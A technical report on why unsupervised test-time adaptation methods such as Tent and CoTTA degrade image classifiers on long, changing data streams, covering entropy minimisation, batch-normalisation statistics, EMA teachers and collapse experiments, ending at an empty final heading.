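# Failure Modes of Unsupervised Test-Time Adaptation on Changing Data

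## What test-time adaptation is and how the update works

Test-time adaptation (TTA) methods update a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. The aim is to keep the model accurate on data unlike its training data. Most TTA research is on image classification. But nobody checks the updates against correct answers, and *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) found that most of the methods tested on long streams of changing images ended up less accurate than the model they started from.

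A delivery vehicle might use a classifier to assign each camera image to one class from a fixed list (pedestrian, cyclist, van and so on). Its developers trained it on photographs from clear days, but in service, fog and rain alter the images, and dust and scratches build up on the lens over the months. The objects on the road are the same as before, but the pixels have changed, and accuracy drops. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) give similar cases: a car in a sandstorm, dirt on the camera of an inspection line, and X-rays from a different machine. They also note that a storm or a dirty lens affects a long run of images in much the same way. Recent images therefore carry information about the next ones even without labels, and test-time adaptation depends on this.

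### Shift, missing labels and the alternatives

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of inputs and labels in training and their distribution in deployment. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds. Fog causes a covariate shift, in which the images look different but the correct class for a given image stays the same. A label shift changes how often each class occurs, as when a hospital in a high-prevalence region uses a diagnostic model trained on equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients. In a concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes. The paper's example is a road surface whose visible features mean "safe" when dry and "unsafe" when wet. Most TTA work deals with covariate shift and assumes that the list of classes does not change. A non-stationary stream is a sequence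 of inputs whose distribution keeps changing, usually with no marker of where, for example, fog ends and rain begins.

Here, a label is an image's correct class, supplied by a person or another trusted source. Every training image has a label, but the images a model receives on the road don't, because the model must keep making predictions before anyone can collect and annotate the new data (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020, *Tent*). The original training data is often missing too. A developer may ship a model without it for reasons of bandwidth, privacy or profit, and reprocessing it on the device may take too much computation.

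The vehicle's operator could leave the model frozen, running the source model (the model as trained and released) with no weight updates. Its error in fog may be high, but because its weights stay the same, a measurement made before release remains valid for the same conditions. Alternatively, the developer could collect and label foggy images, retrain offline and release a new version. This takes labour and time, but the developer can test the new version before it reaches a vehicle. Maharana and colleagues object that methods which prepare a model in advance still leave a frozen model in service, with no way to recover when conditions go beyond what its developers anticipated. TTA is an attempt to solve this problem by updating the weights during use, but nobody has tested the updated weights.

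Whether the model keeps its updates when conditions change makes a large difference. In one-off adaptation, the model starts from its source weights, adapts to a single condition and returns to the source weights before the next one. In continual TTA, it keeps its updates as conditions change, for example from fog to rain to night. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022; a different Wang from the lead author of Tent) set out the continual version. At each step, the model receives the current data, makes a prediction and updates its weights for future inputs, without access to the source data.

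This report follows Press and colleagues in saying that a model has "collapsed" when its accuracy falls below that of the frozen model. Class collapse is the severe form, in which the model predicts one or a few classes whatever the input. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) calls this "model collapse", a term also used for an unrelated effect of training models on generated data. A model can collapse without class collapse if it still spreads its predictions over hundreds of classes but is wrong more often than the frozen model.

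### Logits, softmax and entropy

A neural network usually processes images in batches, that is, several at a time. For each image its last layer produces one number per class, the logit. In the notation of *STAG* (2024), a paper on a later adaptation method, the logit of class i is zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where h is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from the image, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the last layer's weights for that class. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities that sum to one:

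pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has an equal share. With natural logarithms, the maximum is about 0.69 for two classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The formula doesn't use labels, so a device can compute entropy after deployment. Entropy minimisation means changing the model's weights to reduce it.

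On a corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and that heavier corruption came with higher entropy. They reasoned that confidence could therefore stand in for supervision. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) still lists entropy among the widely used signals for adaptation, and notes that using it assumes confident predictions on the new data are usually correct.

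A closely related signal is the pseudo-label, a model's own prediction used as if it were the true label. A hard pseudo-label gives the top class a probability of one and every other class zero, while a soft pseudo-label keeps all the predicted probabilities.

### Batch normalisation and its stored statistics

Many image networks contain a component that gives TTA an easy point of entry. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced it to speed up training. For each feature in a layer, the network subtracts the feature's mean over the batch and divides by its standard deviation. It then applies two learned numbers, a scale γ and a shift β:

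output = γ × (input − mean) / standard deviation + β

During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. After training, Ioffe and Szegedy replaced them with fixed values that represent the whole training set, so that the output for an image would depend only on that image.

In fog, the stored mean and variance are wrong because the features inside the network have a different mean and spread. Normalizing with the stored values no longer gives the features a mean of zero and a spread of one, so every later layer receives inputs outside the range it was trained on. Schneider and colleagues corrected this by recomputing the mean and variance from the images the network receives in deployment. The method requires no gradient and doesn't change the learned weights.

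A handful of images gives a poor estimate of a mean, so they also tried a blend. With n images in the batch, and a chosen number N that acts as an imaginary sample size for the training data, the blended mean is

N/(N+n) × stored mean + n/(N+n) × batch mean

and the variance follows the same rule. With N = 16 and a batch of eight, two thirds of the weight stays on the stored value. They suggest an N between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

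With batch-normalisation adaptation, the prediction for one image depends on the other images in its batch, which Ioffe and Szegedy wanted to avoid at test time. But when the method computes its statistics from each batch alone, a bad batch has no effect on the next one.

### Tent, step by step

Tent, short for "test entropy", updates some of the model's weights as well as recomputing the statistics. Before the stream begins, the program loads the source model, discards the stored means and variances, and freezes every weight except the scales γ and shifts β in the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. It then runs the following loop.

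1. Take the next batch of images (64 in the ImageNet experiments). Run it through the network, computing the mean and variance of each feature from this batch, layer by layer.
2. Output the predictions. These are the ones that the application uses.
3. Compute the entropy H of each prediction and average it over the batch.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how H changes with each scale and shift, and take one gradient step: γ ← γ − α ∂H/∂γ and β ← β − α ∂H/∂β. The learning rate α sets the size of the step; for ImageNet it was 0.00025.
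5. Keep the new scales and shifts for the next batch.

A diagram in the Tent paper shows the update with a plus sign, which would raise the entropy. The correct sign is minus, as in the general rule that Maharana and colleagues give for continual TTA.

Online adaptation continues for as long as data arrives. The model predicts on each batch before updating on it, so a bad update can harm predictions only on later batches.

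Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues changed only a small part of the network because the weights are the only remaining trace of the training data at test time, and changing all of them could make the model drift from what it had learned. When they updated every parameter, the result never improved on the source model. They also noted that minimising the entropy of a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all the probability on the class that is already most probable. To guard against this, they optimised over a whole batch, using scales and shifts shared by all its images.

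### A worked example

Suppose that a figure appears in the fog and the classifier, reduced to two classes for simplicity, outputs 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "cyclist". The entropy is 0.61. To lower it, the program needs the gradient of H with respect to each logit, which says how fast H rises as that logit rises. Two facts are enough to derive it. Raising logit zᵢ changes its own probability at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and every other probability pⱼ at the rate −pᵢpⱼ. Putting these rates into the entropy formula and collecting terms gives the result in *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026):

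∂H/∂zᵢ = −pᵢ (H + log pᵢ)

For the "pedestrian" logit, the gradient is −0.7 × (0.611 − 0.357), or about −0.18. For the "cyclist" logit, it is −0.3 × (0.611 − 1.204), or about +0.18. A descent step moves against the gradient, so it raises the pedestrian logit and lowers the cyclist logit.

When labels are available, training normally minimises the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the model gives to the true class. Its gradient with respect to each logit is the predicted probability minus the target, which is one for the true class and zero for every other class.

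| Signal | Gradient on "pedestrian" | Gradient on "cyclist" | Class that the step strengthens |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label: pedestrian | −0.30 | +0.30 | pedestrian |
| True label: cyclist | +0.70 | −0.70 | cyclist |
| Entropy, no label | −0.18 | +0.18 | pedestrian |
| Hard pseudo-label | −0.30 | +0.30 | pedestrian |

The entropy row is the same whether the person in the fog is a pedestrian or a cyclist. For a pedestrian, the entropy step is in the right direction but smaller than the supervised step. For a cyclist, it is in the wrong direction, and the supervised step would be about four times as large in the opposite direction. The hard pseudo-label gives exactly the same gradient as a true label of "pedestrian".

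A step of size one directly on the logits raises the probability of "pedestrian" from 0.70 to 0.77 and lowers the entropy from 0.61 to 0.54. The cross-entropy falls from 0.36 to 0.26 if the object is a pedestrian, but rises from 1.20 to 1.47 if it is a cyclist. Of these losses, the device can compute only the entropy, which falls by the same amount in both cases.

Tent changes the logits indirectly, by using the gradient to update the scales and shifts. All images share these parameters, so an update based on one foggy figure also changes the logits for the van in the next frame.

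The size of the step depends on the confidence of the prediction. With two classes and a leading probability p, the gradient has magnitude p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), which is zero for an even split. *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) puts the maximum near a split of 0.82 to 0.18, where the magnitude is about 0.22. At 0.99 it is below 0.05. Predictions that are already confident therefore contribute little, and moderately confident ones account for most of the change. Hard pseudo-labels, by contrast, produce a large gradient when the prediction is uncertain. For a prediction of 0.51 to 0.49, the magnitude is 0.49, close to the two-class maximum, although the choice of label is nearly arbitrary.

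### Learning from a teacher's prediction

Self-training means updating a model on pseudo-labels, its own or those of a second copy called the teacher. In the form that Wang, Fink and colleagues use, the adapting model is the student, with probabilities pᵢ, and the teacher's probabilities p′ᵢ take the place of the label in the cross-entropy:

L = −Σᵢ p′ᵢ log pᵢ

The gradient on each logit is then pᵢ − p′ᵢ, the student's probability minus the teacher's. If the student gives 0.7 to "pedestrian" and 0.3 to "cyclist", and the teacher gives 0.4 and 0.6, the gradients are +0.3 and −0.3, so the step lowers the student's probability for "pedestrian", its first choice. Entropy minimisation never lowers the probability of the first choice in the two-class case. Whether the step helps depends on whether the teacher, which also has no labels, is right.

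Both copies begin with the source weights. After each student update, the teacher's weights move a small way towards the student's:

teacher ← α × teacher + (1 − α) × student

Here α is a smoothing factor, not the learning rate. If it were 0.99, the teacher's weights would move one hundredth of the way toward the student's at each update. The teacher is called an EMA teacher because its weights are an exponential moving average of the student's. Wang, Fink and colleagues chose this average because averaged weights often predict more accurately than the latest ones, though over a long run the average can absorb the student's mistakes. The system outputs the teacher's prediction. When the source model has low confidence in an image, the system also averages the teacher's predictions over several randomly altered versions of that image to get a steadier pseudo-label. The student's updates can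 reach every weight in the network, whereas Tent changes only the scales and shifts.

The two forms are closely related. If the student's own prediction replaces the teacher's, the loss becomes the entropy, which is Tent's objective. The update matches Tent's only if the gradient also runs through the pseudo-label. If the pseudo-label is held constant, pᵢ − p′ᵢ is zero and the weights do not change.

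### What the early tests showed

These methods earned their reputation on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and applied 15 artificial corruptions at five levels of severity each, producing 75 altered versions of every image. The corruptions fall into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. Gaussian noise imitates low light, impulse noise imitates bit errors, and frost imitates ice crystals on a lens. Networks tested on the benchmark should not have trained on its images.

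The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption, the tester adds up a network's error rates at the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, has an error rate of 23.9% on clean ImageNet images and an mCE of 76.7.

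Schneider and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%, and lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 62.2, by recomputing the batch-normalisation statistics without any learning. With batches of eight images, accuracy reached 48.6%. Every family of networks they tried improved, typically by about ten points of mCE.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues reported that Tent had an error of 44.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics alone and 50.2% for a network trained on adversarial noise. Tent did not change training and needed only one extra gradient computation per image. On CIFAR-10-C, the ten-class counterpart, Tent cut error at the highest severity from the frozen model's 40.8% to 14.3%.

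A year later Rusak and Schneider (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, reached an mCE of 22.0 on ImageNet-C and 8.5% error on CIFAR-10-C with self-learning, which in their usage includes entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling. They recommended these methods to anyone using machine learning in the real world, describing them as easy to implement, robust to the choice of settings and independent of the original training data. The idea probably spread because the gains were large, the code was short, and it could be tried on any released network with batch normalisation.

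The same early papers also report failures, which got less attention. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions so that each batch held a mixture, recomputing the statistics lowered the error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. For a very large network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the correction slightly worsened the mCE, from 45.7 to 47.3, which suggests that broader training can remove some of the need for adaptation. Tent raised the error of a model trained on handwritten digits from 71.3% to 79.8% when it was tested on photographed house numbers. Tent also brought no improvement on ImageNetV2, a re-collected test set whose images differ from the originals in natural, unplanned ways.

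The tests were also short. Press and colleagues note that the usual evaluation on ImageNet-C adapted the model to each combination of corruption and severity separately, starting from the pretrained weights every time. With 50,000 images per combination and batches of 64, each run lasted about 780 updates.

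## Why minimising entropy can make a model worse

After the first few hundred updates, further updates still lower the entropy but may not improve accuracy, because entropy does not depend on which class is correct. With 1,000 classes, there are 1,000⁶⁴ ways to assign each image in a batch of 64 a single class with full confidence. All of them have zero entropy, but only one labels every image correctly.

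Often the easiest of these solutions for a network to reach is to give the same answer for every image. In the vehicle example, a classifier that gives "pedestrian" a probability of one for every image has the same entropy as a perfect classifier. Han and colleagues point out that the entropy gradient vanishes in two cases, a uniform prediction and a fully confident one. Both follow from the gradient on each logit, −pᵢ(H + log pᵢ). With equal probabilities, log pᵢ equals −H for every class, so the bracket is zero. But entropy is at its maximum there, and descent moves away as soon as one class is slightly ahead. With full confidence, the gradient is zero because entropy has reached its minimum. A model that gives every image the same fully confident answer therefore gets no gradient from later images, so further adaptation can't correct it.

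When Han and colleagues ran Tent through a sequence of ImageNet-C corruptions, performance dropped sharply at the third one, impulse noise. The class probabilities for different images converged to a single point. They add that a low learning rate can keep entropy minimisation stable but slows adaptation.

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023) defines this kind of failure formally, using Yₜ for the true class at step t and Ŷₜ for the predicted class. A model has collapsed from some step onwards if, for some set of classes S, images from S keep arriving, Pr(Yₜ ∈ S) > 0, but the probability that the model predicts any class in S goes to zero, Pr(Ŷₜ ∈ S) → 0. This definition is broader than class collapse because it includes a model that stops predicting just one class out of a thousand.

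### Two shortcuts in the logits

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, describe two ways for a network to lower its entropy without learning anything useful about the images. It can inflate the size of its logits, or it can align the logits of all images with one dominant class. They measure the size as the length of the logit vector u:

‖u‖ = √(Σᵢ uᵢ²)

They measure the alignment as "center dominance":

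‖ū‖ / ‖u‖

where ū is the average logit vector over many images. The ratio is near zero when the logit vectors of different images point in different directions and cancel out in the average. It is near one when every image gets almost the same logits.

To see why larger logits lower the entropy, multiply all the logits of an image by a factor k. Differentiating the entropy with respect to k gives

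dH/dk = −k Σᵢ pᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)²

where z̄ is the average of the logits zᵢ, weighted by the probabilities pᵢ. The sum is a variance, so it is never negative, and entropy falls as k grows unless all the logits are equal. The order of the classes does not change. Inflation alone therefore leaves accuracy where it was, but makes the model more confident in its mistakes as well as in its correct answers.

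Alignment with a dominant class changes the model's answers. Suppose the vehicle's two-class model gives an image of a pedestrian a 0.7 probability of being a pedestrian and an image of a cyclist a 0.3 probability, so it classifies both correctly. The table shows the effect of applying the same change to the logits of both images.

| Change to the logits | P("pedestrian") for the pedestrian | P("pedestrian") for the cyclist | Average entropy | Correct answers |
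|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 2 of 2 |
| Double all logits | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 2 of 2 |
| Multiply all logits by five | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 2 of 2 |
| Add 3 to the "pedestrian" logit | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 1 of 2 |

If the logits start at +0.42 and −0.42, adding 3 to the "pedestrian" logit raises the center dominance from zero to about 0.99.

At the start of this example, the two images' entropy gradients on a shared shift are equal in size (0.18) and opposite in direction, so the first step would leave it unchanged. This balance is unstable. A small shift towards "pedestrian", say from a batch with slightly more pedestrians than cyclists, lowers the average entropy, so the next step goes further the same way. If the model's probabilities for the two correct classes were both above about 0.82 instead of 0.7, a small shift would raise the average entropy and the next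 step would undo it. This fits Chen and colleagues' observation that collapse is particularly severe in weaker models, where low initial accuracy makes the entropy gradients less reliable.

Tent can use both shortcuts even though it updates only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers. In the simplest case, the output h of a normalisation layer feeds straight into the last layer, where the logit for class i is zᵢ = wᵢ·h + bᵢ. Doubling every scale and shift doubles h, which doubles wᵢ·h, the part of the logit that depends on the image. Adding a fixed vector δ to the shifts adds wᵢ·δ to logit i for every image. Sharing these parameters across a batch therefore doesn't prevent the model from giving every image the same answer.

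Chen and colleagues measured the logit norm and center dominance while Tent adapted a ResNet-50 to ImageNet-C snow at the highest severity. The network used group normalisation, which doesn't compute statistics across the batch. The logit norm rose rapidly, center dominance increased and the model collapsed. With their remedy, an extra prediction branch that penalises divergence from the original output, the norm levelled off and dominance fell. The shortcuts therefore occur in a full-sized network, but the measurements don't establish how much of the lost accuracy each one caused.

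### A toy model that improves and then collapses

In an appendix to *RDumb*, Press and colleagues reproduced a collapse, including the early improvement, in a model with only two adjustable numbers.

The clean data consists of points in a plane, split equally between two classes centred at −1 and +1 on one axis. Each class has a variance of 1 along that axis and 0.03 across it. To imitate a distribution shift, Press and colleagues rotated the data by 20 degrees and added Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.25 in one direction and either 4 or 25 in the other. The stronger noise is nearly perpendicular to the direction that separates the classes. They rotated the noise by a different angle from the data because, in a symmetric arrangement, nothing would push the adaptation towards the noise.

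They also rotated the clean and corrupted data by 45 degrees, so that each coordinate contained both signal and noise. Batch normalisation rescales each coordinate separately, so it can't then shrink the noise without also shrinking the signal.

The classifier is a batch-normalisation layer followed by logistic regression:

s = γ₁w₁x̂₁ + γ₂w₂x̂₂

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

Here x̂₁ and x̂₂ are the normalised coordinates of a point, s is its score and p is the probability of one of the two classes. Press and colleagues trained the model with labels on the clean data. They then ran Tent on the corrupted data for 60,000 steps, using all 300,000 points at each step and changing only the scales γ₁ and γ₂. They didn't need a shift parameter because the data is centred on zero.

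The line s = 0 separates the two predicted classes. Its direction depends on the ratio of γ₁ to γ₂, and the direction determines the accuracy. If both scales grow by the same factor, the line stays where it is, but every prediction becomes more confident.

With a noise variance of 4, adaptation turned the line to a direction with high accuracy, and the line stayed there. With a variance of 25, the line also reached the accurate direction, but it continued past it to a solution with low entropy and low accuracy.

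A point far from the line has a large positive or negative score and therefore low entropy, whichever class it belongs to. Noise with a variance of 25 has a standard deviation of 5, while the class centres are only 2 apart. If the score depends mainly on the noise, most points lie far from the line and the model's predictions for them are confident, but the side a point falls on has almost nothing to do with its class.

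A simplified calculation gives an idea of the difference. It leaves out the rotation and normalisation, and uses a point's coordinate along one direction as the score.

| Direction that determines the score | Average entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Between the class centres | 0.52 | 81% |
| Main noise direction, variance 4 | 0.46 | 50% |
| Main noise direction, variance 25 | 0.24 | 50% |

With a variance of 4, the noise direction has only slightly lower entropy than the class direction, and gradient descent stayed at the accurate solution in the full toy model. With a variance of 25, the noise direction has less than half the entropy of the class direction.

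The toy example shows that entropy minimisation can first help and then ruin a model even when the data doesn't change during adaptation, both classes are equally common and every step uses all the points. It doesn't show how often this happens in large networks, which have many more adjustable parameters and handle more complicated data.

Collapse is not inevitable. Press and colleagues also ran Tent on a stream of CIFAR-10-C images, and it had not collapsed after 100 million. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) found no evidence of collapse on CIFAR-10-C, at the stream length it tested, for Tent or for EATA, which skips unreliable images and penalises changes to important weights. Press and colleagues cite their result as a reason to test on ImageNet-scale data, since a method can look stable on ten classes of small images and still fail on a thousand classes.

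### Why the weights grow late

The toy model also predicts that the adapted weights will keep growing. Once the line has settled in some direction, enlarging both scales still lowers the entropy because it makes the logits larger. This happens whether or not the line is accurate, so growing weights don't distinguish a model that has adapted well from one that has collapsed.

Press and colleagues looked for the same weight growth in a ResNet-50. They adapted it with ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on weight changes. They ran it on their benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), which consists of 7.5-million-image streams in which one corruption gradually turns into another. The weights grew in all the adapted layers and kept growing long after accuracy had collapsed. However, a close-up of the early part of the run shows that accuracy collapsed well before the growth became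 visible.

The toy model suggests why. Accuracy depends on the ratio of the two scales, and a change in that ratio can turn the line without making the scales much larger overall. Pushing confident predictions closer to certainty makes the scales grow, but slowly, because the entropy gradient becomes very small near full confidence. The relation between weights and predictions is less simple in a deep network, so this is only a plausible explanation of the ResNet-50 result. The order of events was measured, however, and Press and colleagues conclude from it that penalising large weights is not enough to prevent collapse. An alarm based on the size of the weights would have gone off too late in this run.

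### Embeddings that approach the training data and then leave it

In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested the usual argument, that confident predictions tend to be right and are worth strengthening, by removing the images that the model already classified correctly. They split ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise of severity 3 into an adaptation set and a holdout set for measuring accuracy, then ran Tent for 1,000 iterations on several versions of the adaptation set.

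Tent raised accuracy on the holdout set by 12.38 points when it adapted to all the images, and by 10.50 points when it adapted only to images that the source model had got wrong. The gain was still 7.88 points when the adaptation set excluded every image whose correct class was among the model's ten most probable. The images that the model initially got right made up 45% of the data and had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the full set. Most of the gain therefore remained without the images that are usually thought to provide it.

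When a model misclassifies an image of a cyclist, a step that minimises entropy makes the model more confident in the wrong class. But the step also changes parameters that the model uses for other images, so it can improve the features the model computes for many of them.

Press and colleagues looked at the embeddings, the feature vectors h from which the last layer computes the logits. During adaptation, the embeddings of the test images formed tighter clusters that moved apart from one another. At first, the clusters also stayed near the embeddings of clean images. When a cluster of foggy pedestrian images lies near the embeddings of clear photographs of pedestrians, the last layer can classify the whole cluster correctly, including images it previously got wrong.

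After many more steps, the clusters moved away from the clean embeddings, but the frozen last layer's weights still suited the original positions. Accuracy then fell even though the clusters were still well separated. Since the last layer is frozen, the inflated and aligned logits that Chen and colleagues recorded must also come from changes in the embeddings. The two papers may well describe the same failure, one in the embeddings and the other in the logits.

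To measure the movement, Press and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 with Tent for 50,000 iterations on data from ImageNet-C and two related corruption benchmarks, and analysed 16 broad classes. They used two quantities:

- The Silhouette score compares how close each embedding is to its own cluster and to neighbouring clusters. A high score means well-separated clusters.
- The Shift distance is the average distance between the clusters' centres and the mean embeddings of the classes on clean ImageNet validation images, after matching each cluster to a class so that the total distance is as small as possible.

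Each run was split at its point of highest accuracy. The Silhouette score increased in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. During the rise, larger increases in the score went with larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.70), and the Shift distance hardly changed. During the fall, the Shift distance grew markedly, and larger growth went with larger losses in accuracy (correlation −0.79).

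This is good evidence that the early gain and later loss in accuracy occur in a real network, and that the embeddings move differently in the two periods. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the figures are correlations across datasets and some other change in the network could both move the embeddings and reduce accuracy. The turning point also varied with the input data, so the study does not establish a generally safe number of updates.

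### Which gradients do the damage

Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Test-Time Adaptation via Online Learning in Tracked Low-Dimensional Subspace*, attribute the decline to "entropy-deceptive" samples, which drive the weights in a harmful direction because the model is highly confident but wrong about them. The gradients of these samples are more scattered than those of "entropy-truthful" samples, which point in similar directions and can mostly be described by a small number of directions.

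This is consistent with the experiment in *The Entropy Enigma*. The misclassified images that still improved the model there had higher entropy, on average, than the ones removed, whereas Duan and colleagues blame only high-confidence errors.

The correlation matters because adaptation adds up thousands of small steps. If 10,000 steps of equal size all point the same way, the weights move 10,000 step lengths. If the steps point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the typical distance is about 100 step lengths. Duan and colleagues use the difference by estimating the main directions of recent gradients and keeping only the part of each update that lies along them. If U is a matrix whose columns are these directions, at right angles to each other and of length one, and g is the gradient, the part they keep is

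UUᵀg

*Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also found that a few directions dominated across 11,729 batches of gradients, even as the data distribution shifted. The measurement does not separate correct predictions from confident errors, so it does not show whether the dominant directions are the useful ones.

If the harmful gradients were completely random, they would largely cancel out, and it would be hard to see how they could ruin a model. *Blocking the Leakage* (2026) offers an answer. It agrees that the gradients of confident errors spread over many directions, but finds that a small part of each one points consistently into the dominant directions. This part accumulates with every step while the rest cancels. On this account, the dominant directions hold the knowledge that the model needs to keep, and the method removes them from the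 update:

(I − UUᵀ)g

where I is the identity matrix. This is precisely the part of the gradient that Duan and colleagues discard, although both methods estimate U from the gradients as they arrive. Both papers also report stable adaptation over long runs. *Blocking the Leakage* includes a test on ImageNet-C images that the model had all misclassified at the start, in which accuracy was 38.87% after the first pass through the data and 39.69% after the fortieth.

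Two opposite corrections can both work if each limits how far the weights move, or if the two methods' estimates of the dominant directions differ in some important way. Neither result alone is enough to determine which gradients cause collapse in a large network.

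## How self-training accumulates its own errors

Tent trains a model on its own latest predictions, so a mistake in one batch affects the training signal for the next. Wang, Fink and colleagues designed CoTTA, the teacher-student method described in the first section, to slow this feedback. They argued that pseudo-labels become noisier as the data shifts and that early mistakes are then likely to build up.

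Errors can still accumulate in CoTTA because the student trains on the teacher's pseudo-labels and the teacher then averages in the student's weights. If the teacher labels a cyclist in fog as a pedestrian, the student learns the mistake, and the weight update makes the teacher slightly more likely to mislabel the next cyclist.

Researchers generally expected the averaging to prevent this. *AR-TTA* (Sójka, Twardowski and colleagues, 2023) states that the teacher's "added inertia" keeps noisy feedback from changing the weights quickly. The 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues still describes the EMA teacher as a source of stable pseudo-labels.

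### What the average keeps

Let β be the smoothing factor, for which the first section used α. Applying the teacher's update n times gives

teacherₙ = βⁿ × source + (1 − β) Σᵢ βⁿ⁻ⁱ × studentᵢ

where the sum runs over the student's weights after each step from 1 to n. The source weights therefore enter with a factor of βⁿ. At the common setting of β = 0.999, this factor is about 37% after 1,000 steps and 0.7% after 5,000. At 0.9999 it is still about 61% after 5,000 steps, but a CCC stream in batches of 64 takes about 117,000 steps, by which point it is below 0.001%.

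These percentages overstate the loss in one respect, because the student also started from the source weights and still contains them. It is more informative to follow a single update. If uⱼ is the change in the student's weights at step j, the same formula becomes

teacherₙ = source + Σⱼ (1 − βⁿ⁻ʲ⁺¹) × uⱼ

At β = 0.999, the teacher takes in 0.1% of an update immediately, 63% within 1,000 steps, and more than 99% within 5,000. If later updates soon reverse the change, little of it reaches the teacher, so averaging helps against random errors. But a mistake that pushes the weights the same way in batch after batch still reaches the teacher almost in full, after a delay.

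### Averaged and fixed teachers on long streams

In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested whether the delay is enough. They used the training losses from CoTTA and AdaContrast without the methods' other components, such as CoTTA's random restoration of some weights to their source values. CoTTA's loss, which they call the consistency loss, is given in the first section. AdaContrast's contrastive loss pulls together the features of two altered views of the same image and pushes apart the features of different images.

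The experiments adapted a ResNet-50 with each loss, once with an EMA teacher at β = 0.999 and once with an "intransigent" teacher, whose weights stay at their source values. Both teachers recomputed their batch-normalisation statistics for every batch. There were three test streams: ImageNet-C at the highest severity, that same sequence repeated 20 times, and CCC. The table gives the student's average accuracy in percent.

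| Model | ImageNet-C, one pass | ImageNet-C, 20 passes | CCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 18.0 | 18.0 | 16.8 |
| Recomputed batch statistics, no learning | 31.4 | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Consistency loss, EMA teacher | 27.3 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Consistency loss, fixed teacher | 28.8 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| Contrastive loss, EMA teacher | 35.5 | 22.1 | 5.8 |
| Contrastive loss, fixed teacher | 35.4 | 36.9 | 31.8 |

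After one pass, the usual length of a test, the two teachers gave similar results. With the EMA teacher, accuracy began to fall after the second pass for the consistency loss and after the third for the contrastive loss. On CCC, both EMA versions ended with far lower accuracy than the frozen model.

The fixed teacher looks less impressive in the second row, which comes from the paper's main comparison. It prevented the damage, but with the consistency loss, the student did no better on the long streams than a network that only recomputed its batch statistics, without further training. With the contrastive loss, training added about five points.

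A slower average postpones the decline. Over 20 passes of CIFAR-10-C, CoTTA averaged 78.3% with β = 0.9999 and 68.4% with a fixed teacher. When Sójka and colleagues extended the run to 100 passes, the EMA version fell below the fixed one. (This run used ImageNet-C according to the paper's main text, but CIFAR-10-C according to the appendix and its plot.) A value of β that looks safe on a long test can still fail on a longer one, and an operator rarely knows in advance how long a stream will be.

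Sójka and colleagues also explain this by splitting each student update into d, the step that true labels would have produced, and ε, the error that wrong pseudo-labels introduce. An EMA teacher absorbs the accumulated ε and produces worse pseudo-labels, which make the next ε larger. With a fixed teacher, they argue, the noise stays the same over time.

This informal argument puts no bound on how fast ε grows, and the experiments do not measure ε. The claim about constant noise holds only while the data stays the same, since a fixed teacher will make different mistakes in fog than at night. The student can't make a fixed teacher's labels worse, but it can still go wrong itself. In RoTTA, another teacher-student method, a learning rate ten times the default reduced accuracy on the repeated ImageNet-C stream to 4.1% even with a fixed teacher.

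The closest measurement of error accumulation is the negative flip rate, the share of images that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. Across four methods, this rate rose over time in most runs with EMA teachers and stayed level in runs with fixed teachers. It rose even for CoTTA on ImageNet-C, where accuracy was still high after 20 passes. Sójka and colleagues take this rise as a hint that a longer run might collapse. Computing the rate requires labels, so it could not serve as a warning on a deployed device.

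### When label errors take over

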